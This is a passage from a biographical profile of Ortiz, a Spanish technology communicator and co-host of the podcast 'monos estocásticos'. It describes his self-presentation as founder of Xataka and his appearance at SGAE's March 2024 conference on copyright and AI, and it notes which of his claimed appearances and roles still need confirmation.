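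He brought up elderly care partly because, as he told Zavia, not everything could be about the big companies. They then discussed Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Ortiz said was interesting mainly for gossips who wanted to know what "esta gentecilla" (roughly, "this lot") had been up to.

### Interviews and live appearances

Ortiz described his move from engineering to communication and then to AI in an interview on *Hablando entre algoritmos* in April 2025. SGAE's *La propiedad intelectual y las industrias culturales ante la inteligencia artificial* (2024), the programme of a conference on copyright and AI, gives a shorter version of the story and calls him an "informático de letras", a computing person from the humanities side. Spanish schools traditionally separate pupils into "ciencias" and "letras", so the phrase is a small joke about belonging to both.

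The programme then lists him as "Fundador de Xataka". This is more specific than "creador" of digital media, the description in his me.sh headline, and suggests that he meant Xataka there. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, so this description probably also comes from him, and it does not fit well with Breiner's account of how Xataka began.

SGAE, the Spanish society that collects royalties for authors and publishers, held the conference in Madrid on 14 and 15 March 2024. It scheduled *monos estocásticos* for 4 p.m. on the first day, when Ortiz and Zavia were to record an episode in front of the audience and interview other speakers, including Jane Ginsburg, a professor of copyright law at Columbia University; Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher; and Ryan Abbott, a lawyer who promotes a project on artificial inventors.

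The session's title was a play on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, with collecting societies in place of the androids and electric authors in place of the sheep. Its subject was which futures for copyright were certain, likely or remote. Authors' royalties pay for SGAE's work, so its members had a stake in the answer. Most of the other speakers on the programme were lawyers and officials. The two podcasters had 75 minutes, as long as the panel that followed them.

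A TED talk and a radio interview attributed to Ortiz still need confirmation from an organiser or broadcaster. His work as a trainer also needs confirmation, and a course page from a school or client would establish what he teaches.
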